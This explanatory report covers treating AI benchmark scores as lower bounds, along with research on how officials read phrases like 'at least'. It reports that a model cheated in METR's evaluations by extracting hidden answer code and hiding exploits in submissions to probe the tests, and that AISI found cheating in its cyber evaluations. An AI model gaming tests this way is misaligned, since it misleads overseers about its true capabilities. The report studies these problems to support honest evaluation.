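If all 82 problems were unsolvable from their descriptions, a model could fairly score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. An official who read that figure as "the best models still fail a fifth of the time" would have blamed the models for failures caused mostly by faults in the test.

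Faulty tests that reject correct work can only lower a model's score. The model's true ability is still at least as high as the score, so the score remains a valid lower bound, though a looser one than accurate tests would give.

A score may not be a lower bound if the model has had prior exposure to information about the test problems. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

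OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification number. This is good evidence that the models were trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores, so nobody can subtract the right amount. The faulty tests don't cancel it out either. A score on SWE-bench Verified is at best a lower bound on how many of these 500 bugs a model can fix, and it is not a lower bound on how well the model would do on bugs that weren't in its training data.

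An evaluator can check for exposure by comparing scores on public tasks with scores on similar private ones. METR (2026) did this in a post on how its analysis choices affect time horizons. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the time horizon at a 50% success rate by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the ones responsible for most of the drop. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at those few tasks. The comparison can show that a score depends on the public tasks, but not why. Until the reason is known, it is safer to use the lower figure as the bound.

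Evaluators also need to repeat the check. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of exposure in it. OpenAI later audited it too, after the best scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Cheating

A model can also pass a task without doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face.

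METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Only the top row is plausibly a lower bound. If an examiner gives no marks for the answers a candidate copied, the remaining marks are for her own work, and she may know more than those marks reflect. Counting the copied answers would give her credit for something else. Breaking into a hidden file does take skill, but a software engineering test isn't meant to measure that skill. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR would have learned the most from about the model.

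Even the 11.3-hour estimate is too high if METR missed some of the cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review was for confidential information and that METR didn't change its conclusions as a result.

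Evaluators can check for cheating by reading the successful runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, some staff look for more by hand, and several people then review every flagged run. An evaluator who reports an automatic score without looking at how the model got it doesn't know whether the successes are real.

### Time horizons and the limits of the task suite

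The argument that a score is a lower bound works best for a simple count of solved tasks, because an extra success can only raise the count. A time horizon isn't a count. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks. If t is the time a task takes a skilled human, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

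An extra success can lower the estimated time horizon, h. METR showed this by taking Claude Opus 4.6's results and changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's performance was now strictly better, but h fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell below 50% at a shorter task length.

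METR made a mistake with a similar effect. Its software included a term that penalised steep curves, which raised the estimated time horizons of the strongest models. When METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, the estimated 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Anyone who had described one of the old values as a minimum would have had to withdraw that claim, even though the model had not changed.

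Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its suite and estimated the rest. METR probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks labelled as longest, which would make the best models look better than they are. METR's rough correction for this cuts those models' time horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

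*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. When METR combined its correction for uncertain task lengths with other curves and used only private tasks, its lowest estimate was 5 hours 9 minutes. These fairly severe checks support "at least 5 hours" but not "at least 12 hours", so in this case the bottom of the interval was a good guide to what the evidence could support.

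METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview shows how easily a test's measurement limit can be mistaken for a lower bound. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and reported a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR could not measure reliably beyond that point. "At least 16 hours" meant that the estimate had reached the end of the range METR could measure, but METR had not ruled out 12 hours. If an official wants a number that the true value very probably exceeds, 8.5 hours is the better choice, though even that leaves out the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

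METR has since extended its tests and published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Longer tasks help with the shortage at the top of the range, but not with cheating or uncertain human times.

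### From the test to the world

Even a sound lower bound on test performance is not a lower bound on harm. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, and said it didn't know whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In a real attack, the first failed attempt might alert the victim and prevent the other nine. METR's tasks are also easier than real work in several ways, which Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes from METR's paper: software can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, and few of them limit resources or punish mistakes. The difference may be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's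 agents succeeded at 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The comparison is loose because OpenAI and METR use different tasks and methods, but it is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a minimum for real work. In chemistry and biology, someone with a correct answer to a DualChem question must still get the materials and carry out the procedure.

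### When to call a score a lower bound

An official who sees the phrase "lower bound" can put these questions to the evaluator:

1. How many attempts did the model make, and what is the lower limit once chance is taken into account?
2. Does the score use the model's first answer, or the best of several? Did the software tell the model whether it was right?
3. Does the score hold up on tasks that the model can't have seen in training?
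4. Did anyone read the successful runs, and did cheating count as failure?
5. If the number comes from a fitted curve, is it the bottom of the interval or the middle? Does it survive other reasonable ways of analysing the data?

If the evaluator can't answer one of these questions, she can still report what the model scored and how she tested it, but she shouldn't claim that the true value is at least that high.

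She should also name the quantity that the number bounds, because one result can support very different statements. AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts support the following, with 95% confidence where there is a percentage:

| Quantity | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| Whether this version can finish the attack under AISI's protocol | It can |
| Success rate per attempt under that protocol | At least about 9% |
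| Chance of at least one success in ten new attempts under that protocol | At least about 60% |
| Success rate per attempt with the best elicitation | At least about 9%, and probably higher |
| Success rate against a well-defended network | No lower bound |

Time horizons need the same care because the name is easy to misread. The hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and METR (2026) warns that they are not the length of time an AI can work independently. An official who reads "at least 5 hours" as five hours of unsupervised work is treating the score as a bound on something METR didn't measure.

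## How readers understand "at least" and "more than"

An evaluator whose result has passed these checks may write that a model succeeds in "at least 30%" of attempts. Literally, this means that the success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, but readers usually also draw conclusions from the evaluator's choice of number and phrase.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews the research on such single-bound statements, much of it by Teigen's own group at the University of Oslo. Listeners expect the true value to be close to the stated bound, because they assume that a speaker with a much higher value in mind would have named a higher bound. If a climate scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", listeners expect something like 1.7. "More than" also suggests that the amount is large. "More than 100" students at a lecture suggests high attendance and "less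 than 150" suggests low attendance, although both could describe the same lecture. The choice between "more than" and "less than" can also reveal what the speaker is concerned about.

### A value close to the bound

*Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions* (Cummins, Sauerland and Solt, 2012) measured how close people's estimates are to the bound. Online, 1,200 people read a one-sentence newspaper report saying, for example, that "more than 100" people had attended a public meeting about a new highway. Half estimated the attendance with a single number and half with a range. The table gives the median answers, each based on about 100 people.

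| Phrase in the report | Single estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 110 | 100 to 149 |
| At least 100 | 101 | 100 to 125 |
| More than 110 | 112 | 110 to 127.5 |
| At least 110 | 110 | 110 to 125 |
| More than 93 | 94 | 93 to 100 |
| At least 93 | 93 | 93 to 100 |

People allowed for the widest range above 100, the roundest number, and the narrowest above 93. Of the 60 participants who explained their reasoning, 25 mentioned a higher number the newspaper could have used but didn't. One thought that if more than 150 people had come, the newspaper would have written "more than 150".

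That reasoning is sensible for a newspaper that knows the attendance, but it fails for a capability score. An evaluator who writes "at least 56%" has no evidence for 80% but hasn't ruled it out. In Starace's comparison, changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 56% to 84% (excluding faulty runs). An official who read "at least 56%" the way these participants read "at least 93" would have expected 60% at most.

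The inference gets weaker when the number has already come up. Saying that London has more than 1,000 inhabitants would normally be odd, but it is a fair reply to someone who asks for an example of a place with more than 1,000. Two further experiments by Cummins and colleagues support this. Cummins also found that merely imagining a conversation in which the number is already prominent changes how people interpret such phrases. So if a company's safety policy sets a threshold of 50% and an evaluator reports "more than 50%", a reader who knows the policy has less reason to assume that the score is just above 50%.

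People interpret probabilities in much the same way as attendance figures. *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) reports three experiments with climate forecasts. According to *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory* (Pearson, 2018), participants in these experiments took an "over 50%" chance to mean 52.4% on average, and an "under 50%" chance to mean 48.1%.

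Pearson's master's thesis at Oslo suggests that readers soon forget a lower bound and remember the number as approximate. In her second study, 92 Americans read forecasts about polar bears and rising temperatures, filled in questionnaires for a few minutes, and then tried to pick out the original wording from a list. Of the 48 people who had read that a decline in polar bears was "more than 70%" likely, 12 picked "more than" and 30 picked "about", though most remembered the 70%. For the temperature forecast, 15 of 44 people recognised "more than". The samples were small, and the participants had no particular reason to remember the wording, whereas an official preparing a briefing might take notes.

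### A large amount and a concerned speaker

In one of Hohle and Teigen's experiments, participants read that a glacier had either an "over 30%" or an "under 50%" chance of shrinking to half its present size, and suggested reasons for the forecast. Both phrases fit a 40% chance. People who read "over 30%" mostly gave reasons for the glacier to melt, while people who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons for the melting to slow down. Participants also thought "possible" suited the "over" forecasts and "uncertain" suited the "under" forecasts.

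The direction of a phrase can influence readers more than the number in it. Pearson reports that participants in a study by Hohle and Teigen took "under 70%" to mean about 57%, a higher chance than the 52.4% they gave for "over 50%". But they thought an expert who said "over 50%" expected the event to happen and one who said "under 70%" did not. Pearson also describes an earlier experiment by Teigen's group, in which participants had to discourage someone from buying a product. Almost all chose to say it cost "more than 600 kroner" rather than "less than 900 kroner", even though 600 is the lower price.

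Phrases that point in different directions can also lead to different decisions. Teigen describes a study in which participants read about a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all said they would advise her to try it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. Of the participants who saw only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment. The two phrases were verbal probabilities rather than bounds, but Teigen argues that "more than" and "less than" direct attention in the same way.

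The choice of phrase also affects which forecaster seems right afterwards. Teigen (2025) recalls asking people about two forecasters, one who says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 and another who says it is "not quite certain". Two-thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when he asked another group to imagine that the price had reached $20, two-thirds thought the first forecaster had been more right.

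Readers also infer trends from a single bound. Teigen reports that people expect a warmer day than today when they hear that tomorrow's temperature will be "above" some figure, and a colder day when they hear "below". Hohle and Teigen found that single-bound forecasts could also suggest that a probability was rising or falling. A lower bound on a test score is not a forecast, but an official who reads that a model solves "more than 60%" of a set of tasks may still conclude that its ability is increasing.

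"More than" doesn't always sound like a warning, though. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) reports three studies in which lower limits were more common than upper limits and seemed more appropriate in a wide range of contexts. Part of the paper's explanation is that people reach lower numbers first when they count, and that higher numbers include lower ones. A hall with 150 people in it also has 100 people in it. "Less than" works more like a denial, so people mostly use it to stress that an amount is small. "More than" can stress that an amount is large, but it is also the ordinary choice when nobody has an exact figure. Someone who says that an academic has published "more than 30 papers" may not have counted them.

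In Pearson's first study, with 101 participants, people who read that a forecast about polar bears was "more than 60%" likely to come true rated the situation's severity at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for "less than 60%". This effect seems stronger, but part of the difference is reasonable because any chance above 60% is higher than any chance below it. Hohle and Teigen's comparisons are better evidence that the phrase itself matters, because their "under" forecasts had the higher numbers.

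### What "at least" implies about the speaker

Linguists have noticed that a speaker who says "at least" is more likely to seem unsure of the exact number than one who says "more than". Kennedy (2015), in *A “de-Fregean” semantics (and neo-Gricean pragmatics) for modified and unmodified numerals*, illustrates this with a flight attendant's safety demonstration. If she says that the aircraft has "more than six" emergency exits, perhaps to compare it with similar planes, passengers have no reason to doubt that she knows how many there are. If she says that it has "at least six emergency exits", they will probably be alarmed, because she doesn't seem to know.

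In Kennedy's explanation, "at least six" is true if there are exactly six exits or more than six. A flight attendant who knew that there were exactly six would say "six", and one who knew that there were more would say "more than six", because either is more informative than "at least six". Since she says neither, the passenger concludes that she doesn't know which is true. "More than six" excludes exactly six, so it doesn't lead the passenger to this conclusion.

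When a sentence states a requirement, "at least" may not suggest that the writer is unsure of the exact number. A university that tells students to register for "at least three classes" knows how many it requires. An official may see both uses in one document: "models that solve at least 50% of the tasks need extra safeguards" sets a rule, while "this model can solve at least 50% of the tasks" suggests that the evaluator doesn't know the exact figure.

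"At least" suggests that the writer doesn't know the exact figure. An evaluator knows the model's exact score, but not the elicitation gap, which is how far the model's capability exceeds that score. If she writes that the model "scored at least 67%", she seems unsure of her own results, so "at least" belongs in claims about the model's capability rather than its score.

The highway experiment suggests that readers leave less room above a bound when the wording admits ignorance. The median estimate was 101 for "at least 100" and 110 for "more than 100". Cummins and colleagues think this may be because "at least 100" leaves open the possibility that exactly 100 people came. Kennedy's theoretical account, in which "at least" shows that the speaker is unsure, is compatible with the experiment's finding that readers still settle close to the number given.

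The verb also affects whether readers take a number as a minimum or a maximum. In research that Teigen reviews, people saw test results for 100 batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. When asked, they typically said that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5 hours. They chose the top value for "can" even when only 5% to 10% of the batteries had lasted that long. Evaluators often write sentences such as "the model can solve 67% of the tasks", which officials will read as a maximum if they interpret "can" as these participants did. Participants also picked high values for "could" and "may", so adding that the score "could be higher" may prompt some readers to imagine an extreme result.

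### Ranges and trust

Evaluators may worry that officials will stop trusting them if they admit any uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text cited an official report that put the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. One group saw only that figure. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

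The range made the figure seem more uncertain but didn't significantly reduce trust in it. The vague sentence caused a substantial drop in trust in the figure, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). It also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report. A second experiment, on unemployment alone, confirmed the loss of trust in the figure but not in the writers, where any drop wasn't significant.

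The second experiment also varied the amount of uncertainty. Some participants saw a range half or twice as wide as the original, and others read that the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. This made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, people may not have known whether a range was wide or narrow. Most officials would have the same difficulty with a range of 15 percentage points on a cybersecurity benchmark.

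Evaluators often present a capability score as a number with a vague addition, such as "67%, but it may be higher". The addition resembles the sentence that lowered trust, so there is some reason to expect it to lower trust too. But van der Bles and colleagues tested uncertainty in both directions, and readers might react differently when the true figure can only be higher. Lower trust can also be appropriate, because an official who relies less on 67% as a final answer has understood the evaluator correctly.

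A range gives readers a figure for the upper end, but they may pay too much attention to it. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) cites a study of risk estimates by Johnson and Slovic, whose participants regarded the upper limit of a confidence interval as the most reliable estimate. A study by Viscusi supported this finding. Johnson and Slovic also found that people saw a risk as greater when given a range rather than a single estimate, usually the average.

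Wiedemann and colleagues ran an experiment with students at German universities. Some read that high-voltage power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide, the top of the estimated range. Others saw the full range, 100 to 2,400. The researchers expected the lower figure to make the risk seem smaller, but it had no effect on how large or frightening the students found the risk. Both groups may have focused on 2,400, or they may have paid little attention to the numbers.

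Ranges have another drawback for capability scores. Teigen reports that people judge a range correct if the outcome falls anywhere inside it, and much less correct if the outcome falls just outside. Suppose a sensitivity test raises a model's score from 67% to 80%, and the evaluator reports "67% to 80%". If another team later reaches 85%, an official may think the evaluator was wrong, although she never meant 80% as an upper bound.

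Admitting that nobody knows the upper limit may not solve this. Wiedemann and colleagues describe a study by Howe and others on forecasts of rising sea levels. People accepted the message more readily when they saw the best and worst cases as well as the most likely one. The benefit disappeared when they also learned that scientists couldn't fully quantify the uncertainty, and AI evaluators usually can't either.

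### Two opposite errors

This research predicts that officials will misread lower bounds in two opposite ways. Some would read "at least 30%" as "about 30%", plan for a model that succeeds three times in ten, and underestimate what better elicitation could achieve. Others would assume that the evaluator chose the phrase because the number is worryingly large or rising, and respond as if the test had found a danger.

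The same person can make both errors, because readers take the amount from the number and the speaker's attitude from the phrase. Hohle and Teigen's participants took "over 50%" to mean only slightly more than 50%, yet still concluded that the forecaster expected the event. An official who reads a lower bound of 30% could likewise tell a minister that the success rate is about 30% and that the evaluators are worried about it.

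"At least" makes readers more likely to mistake the bound for the answer. In the highway experiment, it produced estimates at or just above the stated number, and readers will probably go less far above an unround number such as 63% than above 60%. A bare "can solve 67%" leaves even less room, since readers may take 67% as the most the model could ever do. "More than" and "over" leave slightly more room above round numbers, but they make readers more likely to take the statement as a warning, and adding "could be much higher" probably strengthens that warning. If the evaluator gives a range, readers may take its top as the answer and so overestimate a capability that she has measured only in part.

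There is little evidence that "at least" sounds less alarming than "more than". Hohle and Teigen compared "over" with "under", not with "at least". Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2019), in *The taming of uncertainty*, list "at least" and "minimum" alongside "more than" and "over" as phrases that point upwards. "At least" can also cause a different kind of alarm. Kennedy's passenger worries less about the number of exits than about whether the crew knows its own aircraft, and an official might similarly wonder whether the evaluators know what they are doing.

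Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students, and they read about meetings, prices, the weather, the climate, unemployment and health risks. None of the experiments used AI test scores. Wiedemann and colleagues cite research by Dieckmann and others in which decision-makers rated intelligence forecasts with ranges as more useful than forecasts with a single figure when the event was likely. That is some reason to think people who use such reports at work can cope with ranges, but it doesn't show how they would interpret "at least".

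The warning effect could be stronger for AI because the subject is unfamiliar. Most people can judge "more than 100" students in a lecture hall because they know roughly how many fill one, but few officials know whether a 30% success rate on a simulated network attack is high or low. Hohle and Teigen suggest, according to Pearson, that a phrase such as "more than" helps people judge a probability that would otherwise mean little to them. An official who has no comparison for the score may rely heavily on that phrase, even if the evaluator chose it only out of habit.

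## Writing the statement for an official without overstating it

Suppose an adviser has to explain a test result to a minister who has never heard of tokens. The result comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 post about how the computing budget affects scores. AISI estimated the length of narrow cyber task that frontier models complete four times out of five, called their 80% time horizon. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

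Both figures are for the leading models at the time. The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a small system. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused AISI's results on such tasks, report that the software gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, AISI warned that its estimates of longer time horizons relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The text of the later post gives no margin of error for either figure. But the 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's report that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite with only 2.5 million tokens. The adviser should treat both numbers as rough.

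### Advice from food safety

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) sets out how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, should explain uncertain findings to people who didn't produce them. It draws on a review of 57 papers and two studies of EFSA's audiences: focus groups with 39 people, including officials, campaigners and industry representatives, and an online survey with more than 1,900 responses.

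Two of EFSA's rules apply to lower bounds. EFSA discourages scientists from giving a bound without its probability, because such a bound has no defined meaning. It also advises scientists who can give only a one-sided bound to consider adding a probability for a second value, so that readers don't fix on a single number. For example, scientists who estimate the chance that people eat more than the safe dose of a chemical could also estimate the chance of eating more than twice or five times that dose.

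The evidence behind the guidance is uneven. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that two bounds work better than one, and only four of the studies they reviewed tested the policymakers, advisers and interest groups that EFSA usually deals with. Some of the rules also conflict with readers' preferences. People in the focus groups preferred "about 80%" to a range such as 66–90%, but the guidance advises against "about" because readers disagree on how much it covers. This advice seems right, since people may prefer a phrase that they misunderstand.

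### The drafting steps

1. Say what the model did. Counts are clearer than percentages, so write "3 of 10 attempts" where you can. EFSA gives the example "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep would be affected", in which readers can't confuse the certainty with the number of sheep. An "80% time horizon" invites that confusion, because it sounds as if AISI is 80% sure of its estimate. "Four times out of five" avoids the problem.

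2. Describe the conditions in lay terms. A token budget can become a "computing allowance", and a scaffold can become "software that lets the model use tools". Explain why there was a limit at all, or the reader may suspect that the evaluator held the model back. AISI says that limits keep tests affordable and comparable. Include only the conditions that could change the reader's conclusion, and put the rest in an annex.

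3. Say which way the figure is likely to move, and how far it moved in the sensitivity test. Give both scores and both budgets. A treatment that cuts a risk from 8% to 4% halves it, or lowers it by four percentage points. Readers find "halves" more persuasive, and Hart and colleagues cite research in which it influenced people even when they saw the absolute figures too. AISI writes that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by "~25%". For a model that started at 40%, this could mean a new score of 65% or 50%. The starting budget matters just as much. On SWE-Bench Pro, one of those two benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points, but they started from 16 million tokens.

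4. Say who could afford the extra effort. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, results at large budgets are a guide to what well-funded groups could achieve, and results at small budgets are a guide to everyone else. Prices determine where the line falls. An average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10, so a hobbyist could pay for one. But AISI also mentions MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, where a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. If AISI's most expensive run cost $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion at the same rate would cost about $1,200. A criminal group might pay that for one attempt, but few hobbyists would.

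5. Give the evidence that points the other way. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its post on computing budgets doesn't say how the two time horizons would change if cheating counted as failure. Whenever you mention a weakness like this, say whether the figure already allows for it. Some campaigners in EFSA's focus groups thought that listing uncertainties contradicted the conclusion that there was no health concern, although the scientists had considered those uncertainties before reaching it.

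6. Give the date and say what would prompt a retest. Good reasons include a new version of the model, a sharp fall in the price of tokens, and a better scaffold that anyone can download. Mentioning the retest may also reassure people. Hart and colleagues cite research suggesting that uncertainty causes less alarm when readers learn what the authorities are doing about it.

Any recommended action belongs in a separate paragraph or document. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks, but the European Commission decides what to do about them, so EFSA presents the options it has evaluated without favouring one. Whether to restrict access to a model depends on costs, benefits and alternatives that a capability test doesn't measure. If the finding and the recommendation are in the same sentence, a minister who disagrees with the recommendation may reject the finding as well. If the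 minister asks for advice, the evaluator can still give it, as long as the minister can distinguish it from the measurement.

### Choosing a format

The adviser could present AISI's result in any of these formats:

| Format | How the result would look |
|---|---|
| Score with a caveat | "2 hours, but the true figure may be higher" |
| Single bound | "At least 2 hours" |
| Two scores at two budgets | "Roughly 2 hours with a small computing allowance, and roughly 14 hours with one 20 times larger" |
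| Range with a central estimate | "14 hours, with 90% certainty that the true figure is between A and B" (AISI would have to supply A and B) |
| Curve | A graph of the time horizon at every budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens |

A score with a caveat is short and requires no extra testing, but the same caveat fits every score. Help Net Security quotes AISI's warning that "no single benchmark result should be read as a precise measure of AI capability". This applies equally to the cyber tasks, where a larger budget raised the time horizon sevenfold, and to HealthBench, where it changed almost nothing. An official who sees the warning under both results can't tell from it which one depends heavily on budget. The format makes sense only when nobody has run a sensitivity test, and the caveat should then say that none has been run.

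A single bound works when the reader only needs to know whether a figure is above or below a certain level. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that models complete hour-long software tasks with ">40% success", compared with "<5%" in late 2023. The exact figures would hardly change the point that the improvement was large. A bound also suits an official who wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold in a safety policy. But it conveys the size of a capability poorly, because readers in the experiments on "at least" and "more than" assumed a value close to the number they were given. Most would probably take "at least 2 hours" to mean little more than 2 hours.

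Two scores at two budgets are usually the best choice for the main text. Both are measurements, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess, and the second score gives readers another reference point. The budgets also show what caused the difference between the scores. The main risk is that readers will mistake this difference for progress over time. Hart and colleagues describe research in which people who saw experts revise a probability upward expected it to keep rising. An official who sees "2 hours" followed by "14 hours" might likewise think AI has become seven times more capable since the last test. The statement should therefore say that both scores are for models available at the same time.

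A range with a central estimate shows the effect of luck well. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on "The Last Ones" give a central estimate of 30% and a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. EFSA's *for Communicators*, a tutorial based on the guidance, has a good example of the wording. Experts estimated that 16 of every 100 dairy cows slaughtered in Europe in 2015 were pregnant. They were 50% certain that the number was between 9 and 27, and 98% certain that it was between 2 and 60. The central estimate and the narrower range make readers less likely to treat 60 as the likely answer, although some still will. In two of the studies that Hart and colleagues reviewed, about a fifth of participants focused on an extreme value.

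No equivalent formula exists for the elicitation gap, because the gap depends on methods that nobody has tried yet. EFSA's experts dealt with limited data on cows by combining slaughterhouse surveys with the judgement of six specialists. AI evaluators could do something similar. To use invented numbers, after a model scores 67%, they might write that they are 90% certain that another team could reach 70% within six months and 30% certain that it could reach 85%. This would follow EFSA's advice to give a second value with its own probability. The evaluators would have to label the figures as judgements and later check how often they were right, since specialists may be bad at predicting later scores.

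McFadyen and colleagues and AISI recommend reporting capability as a curve. This works well for technical readers, who can see whether the curve was still rising when the test stopped. For non-technical readers, EFSA advises against graphs of full probability distributions and suggests describing a few values in words. A capability curve isn't a probability distribution, but its logarithmic scale can be just as confusing. The adviser can put the curve in an annex and take the two scores from it.

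### Three versions of the same finding

This version understates the result:

> AI models can complete cyber tasks of about two hours, although their true capability may be higher.

An official would probably conclude that the limit is about two hours. The sentence omits the larger budget and replaces a result AISI has already measured with a vague "may be higher". It also leaves unclear whose two hours they are.

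The next version is alarming:

> Official tests have underestimated AI's hacking ability by a factor of seven. AI can now carry out cyberattacks lasting at least 14 hours, and nobody knows the upper limit. The government should restrict access to these models.

Most of this is loosely based on AISI's findings, but nearly every phrase exaggerates them. "A factor of seven" gives the change without the figures. "Now" suggests that the models recently improved. "Cyberattacks" turns exercises on small systems into attacks on real victims. "At least 14 hours" treats a rough estimate as a minimum, although the true figure could be lower. "Nobody knows the upper limit" is true, but it encourages the reader to imagine the worst. The last sentence is a policy recommendation that the test alone can't support.

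A fair version is longer:

> In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how well the leading AI models solve computer security exercises. With a small computing allowance, they could solve exercises that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, succeeding four times out of five. With 20 times that allowance, the figure was roughly 14 hours. Both estimates are for models available at the same time, so the difference does not show progress between models. Earlier in the year, an average attempt with the larger allowance cost about $10, which many individuals could afford. Scores were still rising at the larger allowance, so the models may be able to do more. However, the 14-hour figure is uncertain because the test includes few exercises that long, and AISI has found models cheating in its cyber tests. The results do not show whether a model could break into a well-defended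 network. We will update this note when AISI tests a larger allowance or a new leading model.

This version replaces "may be higher" with a measured change, and the factor of seven with the two estimates behind it. It explains that the hours measure how long the tasks take a person, calls the tasks exercises, and mentions the cheating and the shortage of long tasks. "Still rising" conveys that nobody has found the limit, without suggesting that there isn't one. If the minister also wants advice on restricting access, the adviser can provide it under a separate heading.

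The word "roughly" breaks EFSA's rule against hedging words. The adviser should keep it anyway, because AISI used it, and EFSA also tells communicators not to sound more certain than the scientists. Asking AISI for a range would be better.

Some readers will see only the first line. EFSA starts with a headline and opening that anyone can understand and puts the details further down. A headline for this note could be "Leading AI models solve much longer security exercises when given more computing", which leaves out the numbers but doesn't contradict them.

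Nobody has tested this wording on officials, so the adviser should show it to a few colleagues who don't work on AI and ask them, "What does this note say?" Hart and colleagues found only one study that explicitly asked participants what a forecast said. Most studies asked how people felt about the information or what they would do. If a colleague answers "AI can hack for 14 hours," the sentence that led to that reading needs rewriting.

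### When extra effort barely changes the score

Officials should also hear about tests in which more effort made little difference. HealthBench is a good example, because McFadyen and colleagues found that a far larger budget raised the average score by only 0.3 points. An adviser could write:

> Six leading AI models replied to 100 difficult medical conversations. Giving them over 600 times more computing power for each conversation barely changed the average score. Asking for several answers helped, but only if someone could tell which was best.

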